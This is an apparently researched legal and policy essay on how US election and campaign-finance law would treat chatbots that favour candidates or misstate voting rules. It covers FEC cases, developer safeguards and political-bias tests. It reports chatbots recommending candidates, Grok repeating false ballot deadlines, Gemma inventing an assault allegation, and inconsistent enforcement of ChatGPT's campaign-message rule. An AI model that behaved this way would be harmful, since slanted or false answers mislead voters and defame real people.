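The Munich reasoning oddly favours deliberate steering when the output is an opinion. If protection depends on a conviction that people at the company hold, a developer that has written down its political views and trained its model to express them has a better claim than one whose model picked up the same views from the internet. Steering would add little responsibility, because the output already counts as the company's own. The Munich judges did not draw that conclusion, and the Berlin reasoning supports the opposite one. Google won there partly because it had not steered the content, and a developer that told its model to prefer one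 party's sources would find that much harder to argue.

Most political slant harms nobody's reputation, so the weak protection could matter more if a German legislature required chatbots to be politically balanced. The government could defend the law by citing the Munich court's view that a generated opinion is not a conviction that people at the company hold. A developer could dispute that view by pointing to a documented political policy, but it would have little basis for doing so if it had never decided on its model's politics.

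## Could a chatbot that favours a candidate break election law?

A chatbot that tells people whom to vote for may give a candidate something that campaigns usually have to pay for, even though it defames nobody. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that before the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a liberal Democrat named Taylor asked Claude how to vote strategically to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, and not for Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

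Claude was answering a question about tactics, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted Bass to win. Even if the company had trained Claude to prefer her, federal campaign finance law would not have applied, because it covers only elections for Congress and the presidency. The same advice about a Senate race would fall under the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the Act in civil cases, and the Justice Department can prosecute people who violate it knowingly and wilfully.

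### Gifts and independent spending

The Act defines a contribution as money or "anything of value" that someone gives for the purpose of influencing a federal election. Corporations may not contribute to candidates, and a campaign may not knowingly accept a corporate contribution. The ban includes in-kind contributions, which are goods or services that a campaign gets free or below the usual price. A developer that sells business accounts for its chatbot would probably break the law by giving 200 of them to the campaign of the fictional Senator Hale.

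The company could defend itself by showing that it had a business reason and offered the same terms to similar customers. In 2018 the Federal Election Commission let Microsoft give free account security to customers who were likely targets in an election, because a hacked campaign would have hurt Microsoft's brand.

Companies have much more freedom when they spend on their own political messages. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not ban corporations from spending independently to support or oppose candidates. But if a company spends in cooperation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request or suggestion, the law treats the spending as a contribution, which a corporation may not make.

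Suppose a developer that has never spoken to Hale's campaign adds a line to its system prompt telling the model to recommend her whenever someone asks about the race. *Citizens United* would protect the company much as it protects one that buys a full-page advertisement for her. The company would still have a duty to disclose, because anyone who spends more than $250 in a year on independent messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate has to report it.

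It is hard to tell when the cost of a chatbot's recommendations reaches the $250 reporting threshold. An engineer can write the instruction in a minute, and the computing for one answer costs very little, but the model may give the recommendation millions of times. The reporting rules were designed for messages that come with a bill, such as an invoice from a television station.

Foreign developers have less freedom, because federal law bars foreign nationals and foreign companies from both contributing to American election campaigns and spending independently on elections. A Chinese company that instructed its model to recommend Hale could violate this ban, which an American competitor would not face, although the FEC would struggle to collect a fine from it.

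### When the campaign asks

If Hale's campaign manager had asked for the line in the system prompt, the company may well have made an illegal contribution, though the Commission's regulations make this less certain. They treat a communication as coordinated only if someone other than the campaign paid for it, the campaign was involved in one of several listed ways, such as requesting it, and the communication is of a certain kind.

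The obstacle is the last test, which requires the communication to be either a broadcast, cable or satellite message about a candidate shortly before an election, or a "public communication". Public communications include newspapers, billboards and mass mailings, but exclude internet messages unless someone has paid to place them on another person's website.

The Commission applied this exception to Elon Musk's social network X. On 12 August 2024, Musk and Donald Trump talked live on X for more than two hours, and Musk supported Trump's candidacy. About a million people listened, according to press reports. The campaign-reform group End Citizens United complained that X had in effect financed a campaign event, and that its employees had worked on technical problems during the broadcast.

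The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2025) assumed for the sake of argument that X had paid for the event, and found that Trump had been materially involved in it. But X had carried the conversation on its own platform, so it was not a public communication and could not be a coordinated one. The commissioners dismissed the complaint by four votes to none on 29 April 2025, as the FEC's *MUR #8301* records. (MUR stands for "matter under review", the Commission's name for an enforcement file.)

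A chatbot usually answers on its developer's own website or app, so the same reasoning would apply. If a campaign asked a company to make its model recommend the candidate and the company agreed, the recommendations would still not be coordinated communications. That is a strange result for a law against corporate gifts to candidates. The internet rule dates from 2006, when the Commission wanted to avoid regulating bloggers and other people who discussed politics online.

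The exception may not cover a developer that pays a phone maker or a search company to carry its chatbot, because the developer has arguably placed the answers on someone else's service for a fee. The rule against free services is a bigger risk. Changing a model's behaviour for a client is skilled work, and consultants already charge campaigns for advice on getting better chatbot answers. The Commission quoted that rule in the X case but did not analyse whether it covered the work of X's technicians. A later Commission could treat hosting a conversation as a communication but re-engineering a product for a campaign as a service. A developer would be unwise to rely on the X decision if its emails showed that a campaign had requested the change.

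### Twitter, Gmail and business reasons

A campaign is unlikely to put such a request in writing, so most disputes would be about the company's purpose. The Commission has long held that a company acting for genuine business reasons is not trying to influence an election, even if a candidate benefits. It applied this view to the companies that distributed *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's 2004 film attacking President George W. Bush.

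Twitter used this defence after it blocked a newspaper story three weeks before the 2020 presidential election. On 14 October the New York Post published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter stopped users from linking to the story, and users who had already shared it couldn't post again until they deleted the link. Three complaints accused Twitter of making an illegal in-kind contribution to Biden's campaign.

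Twitter replied that it had applied existing rules against sharing hacked material and private information. The head of its site integrity team swore that federal agencies had warned of foreign "hack-and-leak" operations, and that he had heard rumours of one involving Hunter Biden. The FEC accepted this explanation in its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021). It was unclear whether the material had been hacked, but the Commission considered only what Twitter had believed at the time and why it had written the rules. In its reports to investors, Twitter said that untrustworthy content could hurt its business.

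The Commission also considered whether Twitter had been fair. The complainants pointed out that Twitter had allowed links to a New York Times story about Trump's leaked tax returns. The Commission answered that the Times had described the returns without reproducing them, while the Post's images showed email addresses and phone numbers. Twitter could therefore have blocked the Post's story under its privacy rule alone.

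The evidence in the Gmail case was closer to the kind that researchers collect about chatbots. Computer scientists at North Carolina State University opened 102 email accounts, subscribed them to the mailing lists of presidential, Senate and House candidates, and recorded which messages went to spam between July and November 2020. In accounts left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican candidates' emails to spam but only 8.2% of Democratic candidates'. Microsoft's Outlook sent more of the Democrats' emails to spam, 95.8% compared with 75.4% of the Republicans'.

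User behaviour changed Gmail's results a great deal. When the researchers moved every message from the spam folder to the inbox, Gmail's spam rate fell to 5.34% for Republicans and zero for Democrats. Google objected that the study had used only 34 Gmail addresses, with four in each group that tested user behaviour, and that Republican and Democratic campaigns do not send identical emails. The researchers wrote that they had no reason to think the companies had created the biases deliberately.

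Republican Party committees nevertheless complained that Google had made an illegal contribution to Biden and other Democrats. In January 2023 the Commission found no reason to believe this, which closes a case before any investigation. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) said that even a sound study would show only that the filter affected the parties differently, not that Google ran it for that purpose. It accepted that Google ran the filter "on a politically neutral basis and for a commercial purpose", though it noted that Google had not explained the difference in any detail.

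A chatbot that picked up its political lean from its training text would be in much the same position as Gmail. Researchers could show that it praises one party's candidates far more often, and the company could answer that it trained the model to be useful and never tried to help anyone win. The Commission would probably accept that answer without asking for internal documents, because the complaint would contain no evidence that the company meant to help a candidate.

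The defence is weaker for the instruction to recommend Hale, because it has the chatbot tell voters to choose a named candidate. The company would need a business reason for that instruction. It might say, perhaps truthfully, that it sells a chatbot to Hale's supporters and that they like hearing good things about her.

### Must the business reason be neutral?

In both cases the Commission's written reasoning put some weight on even-handed rules. But two Republican commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, wrote in *Supplemental Statement of Reasons* that the commercial defence does not depend on treating both parties alike. They cited a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Commission allowed an app to feature only Democratic candidates. The app's creators had planned this because they thought it would attract the most users.

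In their view, a company may sell a partisan chatbot because partisans will buy it. But they kept one condition, that the company must not make this decision in order to get people to vote a particular way. An owner who orders the line about Hale because he wants her in the Senate would not meet that condition, whatever his customers prefer.

Dickerson and Trainor also doubted that the Commission could investigate such motives well. Platforms make billions of decisions, mostly with software they guard closely, and an observer can see political intent where there is none. This argument is strong when a chatbot's lean emerges from training, but much weaker when it comes from a written instruction.

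### The media exemption

A newspaper that endorses Hale is trying to influence the election, so it could hardly use the business defence. It doesn't need to, because the Act has a media exemption. The cost of distributing a news story, commentary or editorial is neither a contribution nor an expenditure unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the publication. The Commission's regulations extend the exemption to websites and electronic publications.

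A company has to show that it is independent of parties and candidates, and that it was acting as the press when it did what the complaint describes. The Commission decides the second point by asking whether the material is open to the public and resembles what the company normally produces, and neither part of the test requires the material to be fair.

Sean Cooksey, another Republican commissioner, would have decided the Twitter case on this ground. In his *Statement of Reasons*, he said he wasn't sure whether Twitter had applied a neutral policy or had used its platform to help Biden. He considered the answer irrelevant because he saw Twitter as a publisher, and publishers may favour a candidate. He relied partly on a 2016 advisory opinion that gave the exemption to a company whose website and app selected news by algorithm. Dickerson and Trainor agreed with him, but the other commissioners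 did not adopt this reasoning.

A company that relies on commercial purpose as its defence has the strongest case if it can show a neutral rule and a business plan. But a company that relies on the media exemption can admit its bias, and may even want to describe it as an editorial position.

Nobody knows yet whether the exemption covers a chatbot. Hale's endorsement would be the easiest case, because the company chose a candidate and tells the public through a service that regularly discusses politics, which is close to what an editorial page does. An answer to a user's private request for voting advice fits less well. The model writes a separate answer for each person, and no one at the company has seen it or published it as commentary. The developer could reply that anybody can ask the same question, and that the Commission has already accepted an algorithm in place of a news editor. But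 Ethiq, the company in the 2016 opinion, was distributing news, and a chatbot that recommends a senator but also helps with recipes and spreadsheets looks less like a publication.

The Commission has avoided deciding how far the exemption extends to technology companies. In the Musk interview case, it did not decide whether X counts as press, a question End Citizens United had called unresolved in its complaint. In another case from April 2025, the commissioners agreed that the exemption covered the books, podcasts and social media commentary of the Government Accountability Institute, a nonprofit that investigates officials. Berg (2025) notes in *AO 2025-04* that they could not agree on a reason, so a developer can cite the result, but it offers little guidance on why the institute qualified.

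The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has been firmer about traditional broadcasters. In February 2025 it voted 4–0 to dismiss a complaint that National Public Radio did not qualify for the exemption and should be regulated as a political committee. The complainants have asked a federal court to overturn the decision, according to the FEC.

The exemption would not help a company owned by a candidate. Dickerson and Trainor mention *Forbes* magazine, whose owner, Steve Forbes, ran for president in the 1996 and 2000 elections.

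### Does a kind word have a price?

Three commissioners have offered companies another defence. In October 2020, after the Post published its story, the Biden adviser Antony Blinken contacted Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, about it. Morell then drafted a letter suggesting that the story was Russian disinformation. Fifty-one people signed the letter, and Politico published it. Complaints accused Biden's campaign of failing to report the letter as a contribution.

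The Commission dismissed them unanimously in 2024. In *Statement of Reasons*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor explained that "anything of value" covers only goods and services with a market price. Campaigns value good coverage, but no money had changed hands, and Morell did not normally sell letters. The Commission's lawyers read the phrase more broadly and would have decided each case on its facts.

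Under the narrow reading, a favourable chatbot answer is not a contribution as long as developers don't sell favourable answers. The number of votes the answer wins doesn't matter, so the experiments on AI persuasion would be irrelevant. But if a developer began to sell prominent placement in its answers, that placement would have a known price, and giving it to Hale for free would then look like a gift of that value.

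The narrow reading is attractive because it keeps the Commission from having to put a price on every friendly remark. But it also creates an odd incentive, because a company could give a candidate something worth far more than a few free accounts, as long as nobody else had ever been able to buy it. Only three commissioners signed the statement, and all three have since left, so it does not bind their successors.

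### Who would decide?

The Commission has published no decision about a chatbot recommending a candidate. It could not have decided such a case during the 2026 midterm campaign, because it needs four votes for most important actions and has had only two members for much of that time. It lost its quorum on 1 May 2025, two days after the vote on Musk's interview.

The Commission had 190 pending enforcement matters in December 2025 and 195 by the time NOTUS published *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, the Commission's chair, Broussard (2026), wrote that six commissioners would be best, "but we'll take four", and asked the administration and the Senate to act.

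President Trump had nominated Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson to the FEC. On 1 December the Senate Rules Committee sent both names to the full Senate in a party-line vote, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on 7 December that the Senate was expected to vote that evening.

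The law firm Perkins Coie explains that if the Senate confirms both nominees, the Commission can again open investigations, approve settlements and issue binding advisory opinions. It would have exactly four members and need four votes to act, so any one member could still block a case. The advisory opinions may matter more to developers, because a company can describe what it plans to do, ask whether that is legal, and rely on the answer if the Commission approves. The Commission could not give developers such answers while people were asking chatbots about the midterms.

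If the Commission dismisses a complaint or does nothing for 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the Commission. If the Commission then ignores a court order, that person may be able to sue the company directly. This process takes years, so it ends long after the election.

### Wrong dates and deadlines

A chatbot can also affect an election without favouring anyone, by telling people the wrong day to vote. Campaign finance law does not cover this, because nobody has given a candidate anything.

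Several groups tested chatbots on voting questions before the 2026 midterms. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. About 12% were inaccurate or outdated and could have meaningfully misled a voter. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

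The largest test, which Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, covered seven services and 63 close races. The researchers reported that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date. They judged that 5.9% could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, as was one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. When the researchers asked in Spanish, 32% of the answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

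These percentages come from answers to researchers' questions, so they don't measure how many people lost a vote. But the errors are common enough that a large service could mislead many people without anyone intending it.

Grok made such an error in July 2024, within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. It gave users the answer, false for all nine states it listed, that the ballot deadline had passed, which implied that Kamala Harris could not replace him on the ballot there. Only paying users of X had access to Grok then, but people shared its answer widely, and it kept repeating the claim for more than a week.

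On 5 August the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk. They asked him to have Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, as ChatGPT already did. Later that month xAI made Grok direct these users to Vote.gov, a federal site. The officials did not need to threaten a lawsuit, and they probably could not have won one.

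Laws against deceiving voters generally punish people who mean to do it. Minnesota, for example, forbids anyone to spread information about an election within 60 days of the vote if the person knows it is materially false and intends to stop someone from voting. That law would cover an engineer who told a model to give one party's supporters the wrong date, but not a company whose model gave the wrong date without anyone intending it.

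A warning matters less here than in defamation law. After the officials' letter, xAI would have known that the claim about deadlines was false, and that knowledge is enough for actual malice. Minnesota's law also requires an intent to keep people from voting. A company that reads such a letter and does nothing may be careless or indifferent, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving that intent.

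Federal prosecutors have had difficulty punishing even deliberate deception of voters. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images with the false claim that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. In 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the conviction because the government had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. A chatbot's mistake would be harder to prosecute as a conspiracy because it involves no agreement.

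A voter who missed a deadline might try to sue the developer for negligence. She would have to prove that she relied on the answer and would otherwise have voted. The company would point to its warnings about errors and to the official website she could have checked.

### How far could a new law go?

Legislatures could write stricter rules, but the First Amendment gives them more room to ban lies about voting procedures than lies about candidates. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that it did "not doubt" that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on knowingly false statements about candidates. Deciding whether someone has described a senator's record truthfully requires officials to judge a political argument, which checking a polling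 place's address does not.

Two California laws on election deepfakes show how that affects rules for AI. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Harris campaign advertisement that used an AI-generated imitation of her voice to insult her, and Musk shared it. California then passed Assembly Bill 2839, which let people sue over deceptive images, audio and video of candidates near an election, and Assembly Bill 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such material. Kohls challenged both laws, and X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued.

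Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down the following August. The law required actual malice, as politicians' libel suits do, but Mendez objected that it reached well beyond defamation, to anything likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. He also said California could have used less restrictive means, such as answering false speech with true speech. The law allowed parodies only with a label, and a label of the required size would have covered Kohls's video.

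Mendez struck down the second law under Section 230 because it would have made platforms responsible for what their users posted. That ruling would help a chatbot developer less, because the developer's own model writes the text. The First Amendment ruling would help more if a court accepted that a chatbot's output is speech. Decisions by one trial judge do not bind other courts, but these fit what the Supreme Court said about false statements in *Alvarez*.

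A state that tried to ban chatbots from misrepresenting candidates would therefore face most of California's problems. A narrow law against deliberate deception about dates, deadlines and eligibility would fare better, but it would miss nearly all the errors that researchers found. Requiring chatbots to link to the official election website would cover those errors and be easier to defend, because the company would have to add a plain fact without anyone having to judge the rest of the answer.

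### What these rules reward

A developer that wants to help a candidate faces little risk under campaign finance law if it acts alone and has no contact with the campaign. It can even help openly if it reports its spending. Its lawyers would tell it to record a business reason for any political instruction it gives the chatbot, and to make sure that nobody at the company writes in an email that they want Hale to win.

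The rules modestly benefit a company that wants to be neutral, because a written policy of treating candidates alike supports the commercial defence, as it did for Twitter and Google. But a company that claims the media exemption does not need such a policy, and the exemption gives it a reason to describe its slant as an editorial choice.

Testing for political bias carries less legal risk under election law than under defamation law. Unequal effects do not prove an illegal purpose, so a report showing that a model favours one party's candidates would not by itself turn the model's answers into a campaign contribution. The company would face more legal risk if an executive learned from the report which party was benefiting and told engineers not to change the model for that reason. A company that never tests is also safe, so election law gives it no incentive to test.

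Developers have the least incentive to check their models' answers about voting. The law does not require them to verify registration deadlines in fifty states, in English and Spanish. The easiest course is to refuse such questions and show a link, which protects voters from a wrong date but leaves them to find the right one themselves.

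## What have developers done so far?

Before the 2026 midterms, several developers had stopped relying on their models alone for voting dates and deadlines. In 2024, Google made its chatbot Gemini decline most election questions and suggest a web search. OpenAI and Anthropic now let their chatbots answer but add information from outside sources. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT shows deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with election officials, along with links to official sites. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in Claude that sends users to TurboVote, a service run by the same nonprofit.

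Anthropic also tested how often Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. Across more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95%. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right. Claude still made many errors about how to vote in the October test of seven services, though the researchers may have used a different version. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

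The law explains little of this, because a company whose chatbot gives a wrong date by mistake runs almost no legal risk. xAI decided to send Grok's users to Vote.gov after a letter from five states' election officials, and political pressure best explains that decision. For OpenAI and Anthropic, commercial interest seems the better explanation, since a chatbot that sends people to the wrong polling place is less useful and embarrasses the company.

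### Campaigns as customers

OpenAI accepts no political advertising in ChatGPT. It also forbids all users, not only campaigns, to produce "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising polls or helping to write a speech that a person will deliver. The volunteer could therefore use it for her speech against a fuel tax. She could not have it turn the speech into emails for different groups of voters, even if she checked every one. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

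Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a September 2026 Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates had disclosed paying for an OpenAI subscription. Paying for a subscription does not break OpenAI's rules. Only two of the candidates said in their filings that they had used it for advertising, but the true number is probably higher. Eric Wilson, a Republican consultant, told the Post that people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, but that nobody will admit it.

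The Post also tested whether ChatGPT enforced the ban. In late July and early August, reporters asked for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. About a month later, it refused the same request. It also wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, then refused later the same day. OpenAI may have tightened its controls over the summer, which could explain the first refusal but would not explain the same-day reversal.

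An earlier version of the ban had the same weakness. When it was in force, the Mozilla Foundation got personalised campaign ads from an ordinary ChatGPT account in about five minutes. The current rule is also hard for a model to apply, because whether a message is "scaled" depends partly on how many people the campaign sends it to afterwards.

No law required OpenAI to ban campaign messages, since a company may sell a campaign a subscription at the normal price. Anthropic, which operates under the same law, prohibits deceptive campaigning but counts "creating campaign content" in its own tests as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil. OpenAI more likely imposed the ban to protect its political reputation, and the ban probably costs it little. The Republican National Committee, its largest political customer in the Post's analysis, had paid it roughly $9,700.

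Usage rules don't address political effects that nobody intended. In March 2026, ChatGPT flagged Republican fundraising links as unsafe but not Democratic ones. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026) classifies this as a malfunction. By late October, OpenAI had set up an election "war room" to look for misuse and unexpected model behavior, according to Parks's *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (2026).

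### Starbuck becomes Meta's adviser

Before suing Google, Robby Starbuck sued Meta for $5 million in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had repeatedly and falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. Meta settled in August. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias and on reducing false answers. Meta would not say whether it was paying him. Starbuck would not say either, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*.

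The lawsuit gave Meta a reason to negotiate, but politics better explains why the deal gave Starbuck an advisory role. He had sued over a false statement of fact, and winning would have brought him damages, not influence over the model's politics. President Trump had signed the "woke AI" order a few weeks before the deal. Meta had already ended its partnerships with fact-checkers and promoted Joel Kaplan, a prominent Republican, to run its policy work. Kaplan issued the joint statement with Starbuck.

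Meta may also have settled for less political reasons. It had said in April that it wanted to remove bias from its Llama models, so it could present the settlement as part of work it was already doing. Taking Starbuck on as an adviser may also have cost less than going to trial. The joint statement named no specific change to the model, so it is hard to tell whether his advice affected the answers users got.

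### Google withdraws Gemma from one website

Gemma is a Google model that developers can download and run on their own computers. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, found that it answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" with an invented story about a state trooper, supported by links to fake news articles. She called this part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not for factual questions from the public. Within days it removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface (Outlook Business, *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*).

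Blackburn was not satisfied and wrote a second letter, which her office released in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She pointed out that hundreds of applications already ran on copies of the model that Google could not recall. She also noted that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that the false story resulted from Google's choices, not an unavoidable flaw in the technology.

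A single question can't prove that Gemini never defames anyone. But a private plaintiff suing for negligence could use a comparison like this as evidence that the company knew how to build a safer model. Mark Walters lacked that kind of evidence against OpenAI. The comparison does not support Blackburn's charge of bias against conservatives. Someone would have to ask Gemma the same question about many Democrats and Republicans to show that.

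Law and politics both contributed to the withdrawal. Blackburn's complaint put Google on notice, which would have helped her prove actual malice. But Google could have blocked just that one accusation. Removing the whole model from a public website within days looks more like an effort to calm a senator who had just questioned the company at a hearing. Google kept Gemma available to developers, its intended users, for business reasons.

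### Names ChatGPT would not write

Fear of lawsuits is the clearest explanation for filters that stop a chatbot from discussing particular people. The names that ChatGPT would not write in late 2024 included Brian Hood, the mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation. Blocking a name is quick and works however the model words the accusation, but it makes the product worse for anyone with an ordinary question, so a company has little business reason to do it.

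ChatGPT also stopped mid-reply when it reached the name "David Mayer". Users spent days guessing which David Mayer had complained. OpenAI then said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it let ChatGPT use the name again.

### Neutrality as a published aim

Developers have also tried to show that their models are politically fair. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. Another OpenAI model grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 by looking for five faults:

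- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had bias scores of up to 0.138 and 0.107, respectively. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

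OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, the estimate would allow almost 1% of those to be biased. OpenAI excluded answers that depend on web search from the test. Its 2026 election policy refers to the test but gives no new scores.

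Anthropic tests models for political bias with pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A model loses points if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which used 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

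Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model did the grading, and that the Claude models under test had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. It also had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. They disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted replies that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model's score can therefore depend on whether the grader counts such replies as even-handed.

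When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model's political lean was "comparable to Grok", as The New Republic notes. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 scored 30 points lower than Grok. This does not refute Meta's claim, because Meta compared Llama 4 with an earlier version of Grok, and a model that leans no further than a rival can still help one side more willingly than the other.

xAI publishes the instructions it gives Grok. Unlike a score, they show what the company asked the model to do, but not whether the model did it.

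### What outsiders measured

In a 2025 survey of more than 10,000 Americans by researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth, raters perceived nearly every major model as leaning left. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and that more users trusted the neutral answers. People preferred them even to answers that favoured their own party, which gives developers a business reason to pursue neutrality.

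Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, used that study's questions to test six models for the Washington Post. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Post then asked every question five times to check for consistency. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college.

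The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the figures for each model. Four of the companies also appeared in Anthropic's test, with older models:

| Company | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test (2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, the Post's test (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
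| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The companies rank in the same order in both columns, although the differences among the top three in Anthropic's test are too small to mean much. The two tests differ much more on the size of the problem. The first column alone would suggest that all four companies had nearly solved it.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space to give context. The 30-word limit makes it harder to present two sides, but Gemini did so in 93% of its answers. The Post also used its own short system prompt, so Claude answered without the neutrality instructions Anthropic gives it in its app. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models were trained than of what an ordinary user sees.

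Even models marketed to conservatives leaned left in the Post's test. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments twelve times more often than right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left overall. On transgender rights, it gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, which is plausible given Grok's history, but one topic is weak evidence for it.

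The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study with a different result for Grok. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Forum AI also reported a 90% failure rate on election questions, but that figure combines errors, bias and poor choice of sources, so it doesn't measure slant alone.

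### Why "neutral" depends on the test

Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against the electoral college, but recommends abolishing it when someone asks. The model would do well on Anthropic's paired essays, but the Post would count its short answer as left-leaning, and OpenAI's grader would lower its score for expressing a personal opinion. All three results could be correct, because Anthropic's test measures how fairly a model helps people who already have a view, and the other two measure what it tells people who haven't stated one.

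Other researchers give chatbots political questionnaires. A Danish team put statements from Denmark's 2022 and 2026 candidate tests to several leading models and plotted the answers on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The team concluded that chatbots are biased and that nobody should use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). This method lets researchers compare models with real politicians, but it requires the models to take positions. A developer that has trained its model to avoid taking sides could fairly object that the questionnaire creates the opinions it measures.

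Every test also needs a definition of the political centre. Schaul points out that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. If majority opinion is the centre, those answers lean left, but they might look moderate in Denmark. The standard of neutrality for an American model would also have to change whenever the polls moved. If the centre is halfway between the parties, a model may have to present weak evidence as strong. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory. That is even-handed, but some readers would consider it a failure of judgment. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about".

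Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. OpenAI can therefore cite its figure of less than 0.01% and a critic can cite the Post's 80% without either of them lying. This helps developers legally, because the FTC would find it hard to prove that a claim of neutrality was deceptive if the company had a reasonable test to support it. But a company can also choose the test on which its model does best.

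### Pressure, customers and the missing ruling

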